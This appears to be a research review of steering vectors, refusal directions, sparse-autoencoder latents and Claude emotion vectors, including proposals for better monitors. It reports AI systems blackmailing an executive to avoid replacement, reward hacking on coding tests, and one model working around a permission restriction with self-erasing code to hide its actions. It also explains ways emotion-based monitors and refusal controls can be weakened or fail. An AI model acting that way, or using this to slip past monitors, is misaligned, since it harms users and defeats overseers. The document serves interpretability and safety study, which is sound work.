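
r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

Removing v leaves the score along a perpendicular direction r unchanged, but only at the layer where one removes v. Suppose the next block computes v·x and adds half of it along r. If v·x is 2 and r·x is 1 before the block, the score along r rises to 2 after it. If v is removed first, the score stays at 1.

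Wollschläger and colleagues observed each of two directions influence the other in this way. They removed one direction while the model read 128 harmful requests, and measured the cosine between the other direction and the activation at every layer. The cosine fell in later layers. Removing a direction also shortens the activation, but this can't explain the fall, because shortening alone would raise the cosine slightly.

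They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ removed, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here "x with μ removed" is the activation the model computes when one has removed μ at every layer so far. The condition therefore covers non-linear effects that build up through the network.

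Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violations of independence to their search and found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that controlled refusal, even though it and the difference of means barely affected each other. Repeating the search produced several more directions, each nearly independent of all the earlier ones. The later directions were weaker, but all had a clearly larger effect than a random vector. Removing several together reduced refusals more than removing one, and removing four or more reduced them more than removing the difference of means. They conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal.

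That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test. The penalty covers only the last token of harmful requests, so the directions might influence each other on other text. The researchers also trained all the directions to produce the same target responses, which they acknowledge may keep the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms. More importantly for steering, these directions leave each other nearly unchanged inside the network but all change the same behaviour, so representational independence doesn't imply selective control.

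Other work on refusal also finds that the angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they give separate control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found clearly distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In contrast, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two directions in Gemma 2 9B that were not perpendicular, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusals in which the model refers to itself. Removing the latents aligned with each direction mainly reduced its kind of refusal.

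### Removing the overlap between steering vectors

The previous section suggested removing the part of one steering vector that lies along another, then steering again. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) did this for pairs of behaviours, at every layer. The corrected vector still produced the intended behaviour, but it could still produce the other one too. Overlap between the two measured directions therefore doesn't fully explain the side effects.

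The correction can fail because it removes the wrong component. What matters for a side effect is how the later layers respond to the vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for this. For a small steering vector v, the change in how strongly the output expresses a concept is approximately

rᵀ F J v

The matrix J contains the change in each token's logit for a small change in the activation, and F converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. The vector r gives positive weights to tokens that express the concept. These three terms combine into a single vector g = JᵀFᵀr, so the change is g·v.

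To steer anger without affecting politeness, v must be at right angles to the g for politeness. The angle between v and the politeness steering vector doesn't matter. This extends the condition for the last layer, where a steering vector had to be at right angles to the other concept's unembedding direction. In earlier layers, g depends on the input, so a vector that doesn't affect politeness in one letter may change it in another.

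*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) comes closer to this condition than methods that compare two steering vectors. It penalises overlap between the weights that activate one latent and the vector that another latent adds. But those weights determine how the autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, and the language model's later layers may use the activation differently.

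Perpendicular vectors can still be useful. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making vectors perpendicular before steering several traits at once, but states that this doesn't eliminate interference. For warmth and sycophancy, the paper used examples written to show only one trait, yet almost none of the activations were high in warmth and low in sycophancy. Changing the vectors afterwards can't make up for those missing examples. In *PERSONA* (2026), where the vectors were already nearly perpendicular, steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, and the effect on carelessness was 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

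### The case for nearly perpendicular latents

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, argue that making latents nearly perpendicular does allow more isolated interventions. Their theory compares the output one would get from changing a single latent cleanly with the output that the model actually gives. If on average K latents are active, with variance σ², and one changes a latent by δ, the average squared mismatch is at most

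½ ‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Here d is the number of latents, μ is the average squared cosine between pairs of their vectors, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the output step can stretch a vector. The limit on the mismatch is therefore lower when the vectors overlap less.

The proof assumes that the model reads each latent along the same vector that writes it (W = D in the notation of the first section), and that everything after that is linear up to the final probabilities. The angles between the vectors then determine all the interference, so right angles give separate control. But these assumptions exclude the influence through later layers that Wollschläger and colleagues measured.

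The latents also can't all be at right angles to one another, because the autoencoder has 65,536 of them in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that each latent's squared cosines with all the others must add up to at least 65,536 / 2,304 − 1 on average, or about 27.4. Random directions would give about 28.4, so a penalty can mainly remove the additional overlap between related latents.

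Miller and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty λ on the squared dot products between its latents' vectors. They then inserted it in the middle of the model, so that all information had to pass through it, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it. They compared three values of λ with no penalty on arithmetic word problems.

The main test used 12 latents for male first names, swapping one for another in 30 problems, in every combination. With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The models' accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly.

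This result mostly concerns the intended effect. Accuracy is a weak test for side effects because, as Miller and colleagues note, the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on the person's name. They also measured side effects more directly, by checking how much of the original answer's wording remained in the same order and how much the set of latents in use changed.

| Penalty λ | Original wording kept | Change in latents used |
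|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty did best on both measures, but the two weaker ones did worse than no penalty. The confidence intervals cover variation between problems, not between training runs, and there seems to have been only one run per penalty. The improvement from the strictest penalty was smaller than the declines from the weaker ones, so it could be due to chance in training. The strictest penalty also reduced how much the latents changed when the researchers swapped animals and places, which makes chance a less likely explanation but isn't a substitute for repeating the training.

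Overlap doesn't always weaken the intended effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours needed less steering to make a model refuse than isolated latents did. The effect of overlap probably depends on what the neighbours promote. Latents close to a refusal latent may also promote refusal, while a latent close to "Mike" may promote a rival name.

Miller and colleagues also swapped the latent for Mike with one that responds to aquariums. The model then solved the same problem, but about a man called Aquaman. Later layers had apparently turned the new concept into a name that fitted the sentence. The intervention was isolated in that the arithmetic stayed the same, but its effect still depended on context.

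### An experiment that would decide

These findings are mostly compatible because the experiments measured different things. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that directions at right angles in one layer can still influence each other in later layers. Miller and colleagues reduced overlap and mainly measured whether the intended change succeeded. Mueller and colleagues measured side effects on unrelated concepts, but they didn't vary the angles between latents while holding everything else fixed. Mueller and colleagues suggest that autoencoders trained for perpendicular latents may fail to find independent mechanisms, while Miller and colleagues expect such latents to help, and neither experiment settles this disagreement.

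One could test this directly by training autoencoders with and without the penalty, several times each, on the sentences with four labelled concepts. One could then steer one concept at a time, using strengths chosen to make the intended effects equal. People or separate classifiers could label the generated text for all four concepts, so that the results don't rely on probes inside the model.

Researchers should run this test on both an unchanged language model and one adjusted to work with the autoencoder, as in Miller and colleagues' experiment. If the penalty reduces side effects in both, perpendicular latents are useful for controlling existing models. If it reduces them only in the adjusted model, the benefit probably comes from later layers learning to read the latents separately. If it reduces them in neither, the higher success rate for names came from a stronger intended effect,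 and reducing side effects would require vectors chosen for how later layers respond to them.

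## What does each kind of dependence allow one to conclude about a model's internal state?

Suppose we monitor a model with probes for two concepts, A and B, and the score for A changes. What we can infer about B depends on how the two concepts are linked.

| Link between A and B | Does a high A tell us about B? | Does a fall in A show a rise in B? | Can we read absolute levels? | What does steering A show about B? | What to check first |
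|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No | No | Yes, if the probe matches known strengths | Whether the intervention changes B, which the data don't predict | Whether they are independent or only uncorrelated |
| Positive correlation | B is probably high too | No, B has probably fallen as well | As above | As above | Whether overlapping probes cause the correlation |
| Loose trade-off | B is probably lower than usual | No, a rise is only more likely | As above | As above | Whether it holds within each context |
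| Fixed sum in the network | The others have a lower total | The others rose in total; B must have risen only if it is the sole other member | Yes, as parts of the total | The others fall in total if the network enforces the sum; steering may break a sum that comes from the data | Whether the total stays constant on inputs chosen to break it |
| Fixed sum made by the measurement | Only that the other scores have a lower total | No | No, only levels relative to the set's average | Nothing, if we look only at scores whose total can't change | Whether the vectors add to zero |

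When features A and B are negatively but loosely correlated, a fall in A is often poor evidence of a rise in B. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, and A is lower on one random input than on another, B is higher on the first input two-thirds of the time. That figure rises to 86% with a correlation of −0.9 and falls to 53% with −0.1.

The last row applies to the 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which add to zero because of centring. The scores are still useful, because centring doesn't change the difference between any two of them:

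v_afraid·x − v_calm·x = (μ_afraid − μ_calm)·x

Here μ is the average activation on stories about an emotion, and neither vector has been rescaled. We can therefore conclude that "afraid" rose relative to "calm", even when we don't know whether "calm" fell.

### Fear and calm in the drug-dose test

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. They varied only the dose and measured the emotion scores at the colon just before Claude's reply. They report that as the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell.

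Because only a number changed, emotional wording can't explain the result. In a related test, the user said they felt great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asked for more. The "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. Since the user expressed the same feeling both times, the higher score reflects the danger of the situation.

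The evidence supports the conclusions that the model distinguishes dangerous doses from safe ones and that "afraid" rises relative to "calm". It doesn't show that the model's representation of calm weakened, because centring subtracts the mean of all 171 emotion scores. Sofroniew and colleagues grouped 41 of those emotions into a cluster for fear and overwhelm. If the uncentred scores of all 41 rise by 3 and nothing else changes, the centred "calm" score falls by 41 × 3 / 171, or 0.72.

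If centring alone lowered the "calm" score, the scores of unrelated emotions such as "proud" and "sleepy" should fall by the same 0.72. A larger fall in "calm" than in those scores would show that the activation had also moved away from the calm stories. Even then, the "afraid" and "calm" curves might reflect a single change. Vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to have negative cosines with each other, so one movement of the activation can raise "afraid" and lower "calm".

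### Emotion scores and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned the choices into a preference rating for each activity. They then asked how Claude would feel about each activity and measured the emotion scores on the words describing the activity. The ratings correlated at 0.71 with the score for "blissful" and −0.74 with the score for "hostile".

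These two correlations are nearly the same finding. The scores the paper lists for every activity give a correlation of about −0.88 between "blissful" and "hostile". "Hostile" alone explains 55% of the variance in the preference ratings, and adding "blissful" raises this only to about 56%. The list also includes 16 unsafe or misaligned activities, such as planning a terrorist attack, most of which have very low ratings. Without them, the correlations with preference weaken to about 0.49 and −0.51.

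A high "blissful" score therefore makes a high preference more likely, but it poorly predicts the preference for any single activity. The highest-rated activity, openly admitting uncertainty, had a "blissful" score of 0.004. Working on something boring had a higher "blissful" score, 0.023, but ranked in the bottom third by preference.

Steering provides evidence that the link between emotion vectors and preference is causal. Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the words describing half the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with each emotion's original correlation with preference.

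The result supports the claim that adding these vectors changes Claude's choices in the direction the scores predict. It doesn't show that each of the 35 emotions has its own effect. More pleasant emotions tended to have a higher correlation with preference (r = 0.76). If every vector contains some amount of a shared pleasantness direction, that amount could determine both its correlation with preference and its steering effect. Removing this direction from all 35 vectors and steering again would show whether any effect specific to bliss or hostility remains. The researchers also chose the 35 to cover both positive and negative correlations, which probably made the match between correlation and steering effect look closer than it would for a random selection.

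The vectors may also have changed how the model interpreted the activities. With the "blissful" vector added at moderate strength, Claude described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the preference test, its description no longer mentioned fraud. A higher rating could therefore reflect a distorted reading of the option rather than a stronger preference for fraud.

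The correlations with preference were about equally strong in all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. A score can therefore predict preferences at a layer where adding the vector hardly changes them.

### Is low calm the same as high desperation?

The "calm" and "desperate" vectors had nearly opposite effects on blackmail and on reward hacking (cheating to pass a test). In the blackmail test, Claude played an email assistant that learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, this version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The reward hacking test used seven coding tasks that have no honest solution. Steering strengths are fractions of the activation's typical length.

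| Steering | Blackmail, strength 0.05 | Reward hacking, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | About 70% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | About 65% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | About 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | About 10% |

These large effects support the claim that both vectors influence the behaviour. They might also suggest that calm and desperation are two ends of one scale. The vectors do have partly opposite effects on token probabilities. "Desperate" is among the five tokens that the "calm" vector makes least likely. Two of the five tokens that "calm" makes most likely, "enjoyed" and "amusing", are among the five that the "desperate" vector makes least likely. Subtracting "calm" may therefore partly amount to adding "desperate".

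But the two interventions produced different text. When the researchers added "desperate", Claude sometimes cheated with methodical reasoning that showed no sign of emotion. When they subtracted "calm", it wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Strongly subtracting "calm" in the blackmail scenario often led it to email the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage.

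A low "calm" score does not imply a high "desperate" score, because anger, excitement and fear can also make a text less calm. In one of the paper's transcripts, both vectors are essentially inactive on a user's excited message full of exclamation marks. Finding the "desperate" score requires measuring it directly, and even that score gives desperation only relative to the average emotion.

The results also don't fit a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model expressed few moral reservations. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model exposed the affair instead of using it as a threat.

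One could separate the two vectors by removing their overlap from each, then steer again. If each corrected vector still increased cheating, neither effect would depend entirely on the overlap at the steered layer. A fall in the "calm" score at that layer would not by itself show that desperation suppresses calm, because centring could also cause the fall.

Whether steering with one emotion makes other emotion words less likely also depends on the question. After "He feels", steering with one emotion made its own word more likely and other emotion words less likely. After "I feel", adding "desperate" also made words such as "angry", "guilty" and "afraid" more likely, and adding "sad" did the same for "loving". Several emotion words can become more likely at once when neutral words lose probability. Without steering, Claude described the unnamed man as "frustrated and defeated" but itself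 as "engaged and attentive", so neutral words probably had more probability to lose after "I feel".

### Emotions or situations?

Even a reliable "desperate" score might not measure desperation. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the emotion vectors track situations that people often describe in emotional language. A desperate character in a story usually has few options and little time. The model may represent this situation directly and complete the usual pattern, in which someone under pressure takes extreme measures. The "desperate" vector would then track the situation because the situation correlates with desperation.

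This is the familiar problem with a difference of means. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 story topics for every emotion, which removes some differences in situation, but the stories add others. One topic is finding a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop. In the "desperate" version, the character's rent cheque has bounced, his phone has been cut off, and he is there to sell his belongings. van der Ben and colleagues built their vectors from stories written by two models, but the problem remains if both models put desperate characters in desperate situations.

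Peiris's evidence comes mainly from the report that Anthropic published in April 2026 with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for unpleasant ones reduced them, whereas the "desperate" score rose before reward hacking. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, also reduced destructive actions. When the model was trying to prove something unprovable, its "desperate" score fell as it settled on a trivial approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that the scores followed the change from having no way forward to having one, whether or not it was any good.

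The link between emotion scores and preference also looked different in the newer models. Emotion scores on preferred tasks correlated with the emotions' intensity (0.35 to 0.43) and only inconsistently with their pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). In Sonnet 4.5, preference was linked mostly to pleasantness, and intense emotions tended to go with lower preference. An interpretation established for one model therefore may not hold for the next.

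Some of Peiris's arguments are weaker. It is not surprising that a model is satisfied with a wrong proof if it represents the proof as correct, since people also feel relief over mistaken solutions. The note also treats cheating in a calm tone as evidence that desperation did not cause it, but an internal state can change a decision without changing the tone of the text. Later, the note claims that steering with "desperate" changed the style of the output but not the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found the reverse. The steering results show that something in the vector affects behaviour, but not whether it is the emotion, the situation or both.

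Peiris proposes a test that uses episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its actions. In one, it worked around a restriction on its permissions with code that then erased itself. Anthropic's report analyses these episodes with sparse autoencoder latents, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but gives no emotion scores for them. If the emotion scores were flat while those latents were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss the behaviour. Peiris also suggests running the autoencoder on the reward-hacking episodes to see whether latents related to cheating become active before "desperate" does. Nobody seems to have published either result or a direct reply to the note.

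The first test would be informative about monitoring but wouldn't fully decide between the hypotheses. Flat emotion scores during concealment are compatible with desperation causing reward hacking, and active scores could still come from a correlated situation. A more direct test would use stories that separate the emotion from the situation, such as stories about calm characters with no way out and desperate characters with many options. One could then compute a vector for each and steer the model with each vector during the coding tasks.

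Peiris also proposes measuring the angles between the concealment latents and the emotion vectors. For a latent related to unsafe code, the ten closest emotion vectors had cosines of about 0.13. Individual cosines can understate the overlap, because a latent may lie partly along many emotion vectors. A better measure would be the fraction of the latent's squared length that lies in the space spanned by all 171 vectors, compared with the fraction for a random direction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that baseline is about 4%.

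### Does the model rely on the direction?

Adding a vector can change a model's behaviour even if the model otherwise makes little use of that direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, using small open models that moved through a maze described in text. In each run, an unavoidable wind carried the model onto a square worth either +15 or −15 points, and in half the runs the model received a warning three steps ahead. They computed a difference of means between good and bad outcomes.

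In the main model, adding this direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions of the same length changed at most 1%. A real warning of a bad outcome changed about 41%. But removing the direction after a warning only reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad warnings from 0.313 to 0.303. The model responded to the direction but did not depend on it at that layer. After the researchers trained the model on the maze with rewards, removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before training.

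The direction's reading depended on the outcome and also on how the model learned of it. A direction computed from runs where the score change was given as a number worked almost as well in runs where it was given in a sentence. But a direction computed from runs with a warning kept only 24 to 55% of its advantage over chance in runs without one, even though the model received the same report of its score.

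These results don't test Peiris's hypothesis, since they concern a different direction in different models. But they do show that the steering results for "desperate" leave open whether the model normally relies on that direction. Subtracting the vector reduced blackmail from 22% to zero, but a fixed subtraction can push the score far below its normal range. A more informative test would hold the "desperate" score at its usual level for neutral text while the model reads the threatening emails. If blackmail then became rarer, that would show that the model normally relies on the direction, whether the direction stands for an emotion or a situation.

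### Representation, function and experience

A high "afraid" score could support three increasingly strong claims: that the model represents the concept of fear, that it has a state that works the way fear does, or that it feels afraid. The experiments on Claude provide good evidence for the first, apart from the question of situations. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that these representations produce and that resemble how a person behaves under an emotion. They state that functional emotions don't imply any subjective experience.

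Whether the states have the full role of emotions is disputed. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, defines a functional valenced state as one with the same causes and effects as a pleasant or unpleasant state, such as joy or pain, whether or not anyone experiences it. He argues that the evidence doesn't adequately separate such states from preferences, value judgements, role-play or attributing feelings to others. For example, Claude might rate fraud low because it represents fraud as wrong, without having any state that works like displeasure.

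Some findings from Sonnet 4.5 make the first claim easier to defend than the second. The same vectors become active for the user, a fictional character and the assistant. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. Such a state could still exist in a form their probes missed, such as one the model retrieves from earlier tokens when needed.

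None of the inferences in the opening table extends to experience. If "calm" falls because of centring, we learn nothing about whether the model feels less calm. Even an exact trade-off in the network would be a fact about representations, and connecting it to feeling would require a separate theory of consciousness.

### When a monitor's score falls

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as monitors that trigger extra checks when a score such as "desperate" is high. Centring the scores, by subtracting the average over all emotions, could stop these checks when they are still needed. Suppose the checks run when the centred "desperate" score exceeds 2. The uncentred score is 12 and the average is 9.5, so the centred score is 2.5 and the checks run. Then the situation gets worse, and the scores for the 41 emotions in the fear cluster, which doesn't include "desperate", each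 rise by 3. The average rises to 10.22 and the centred score falls to 1.78, so the checks stop, although the uncentred score is still 12.

A real fall of 0.72 in the uncentred score would give almost the same reading. The following measurements would distinguish the two.

| Measurement | If "desperate" really fell | If only the fear cluster rose |
|---|---|---|
| Centred scores of unrelated emotions, such as "proud" | Hardly change | Fall by 0.72 |
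| "Desperate" score minus "proud" score | Falls | Stays the same |
| Score with a neutral-text average subtracted from the vector instead | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Probe trained on texts that vary desperation and fear separately | Falls | Stays the same |
| Behaviour when the model continues many times from this point | Cheating becomes rarer, if desperation drives it | No fall in cheating for this reason |

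More fear can raise the score based on neutral text, because that score's vector includes whatever emotional texts have in common. This score therefore errs in the opposite direction from the centred score, so a fall in both is better evidence than a fall in either one. The probe trained on texts that vary fear and desperation separately is the most useful, because it also removes the interference caused by overlap between their vectors.

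A score can also fall because the monitor reads activations after normalisation, when a large new component can shrink every other score. One should therefore compare the scores before and after that step. A small fall may be noise, which one can check by rewording the passage.

If all these checks point to a real fall in desperation, rising fear may still have caused it, because later layers can lower one feature in response to another. One could test this by reducing fear at an early layer and reading desperation at a later one with the separately trained probe. If the desperation score recovers, the two concepts compete inside the network on that input.
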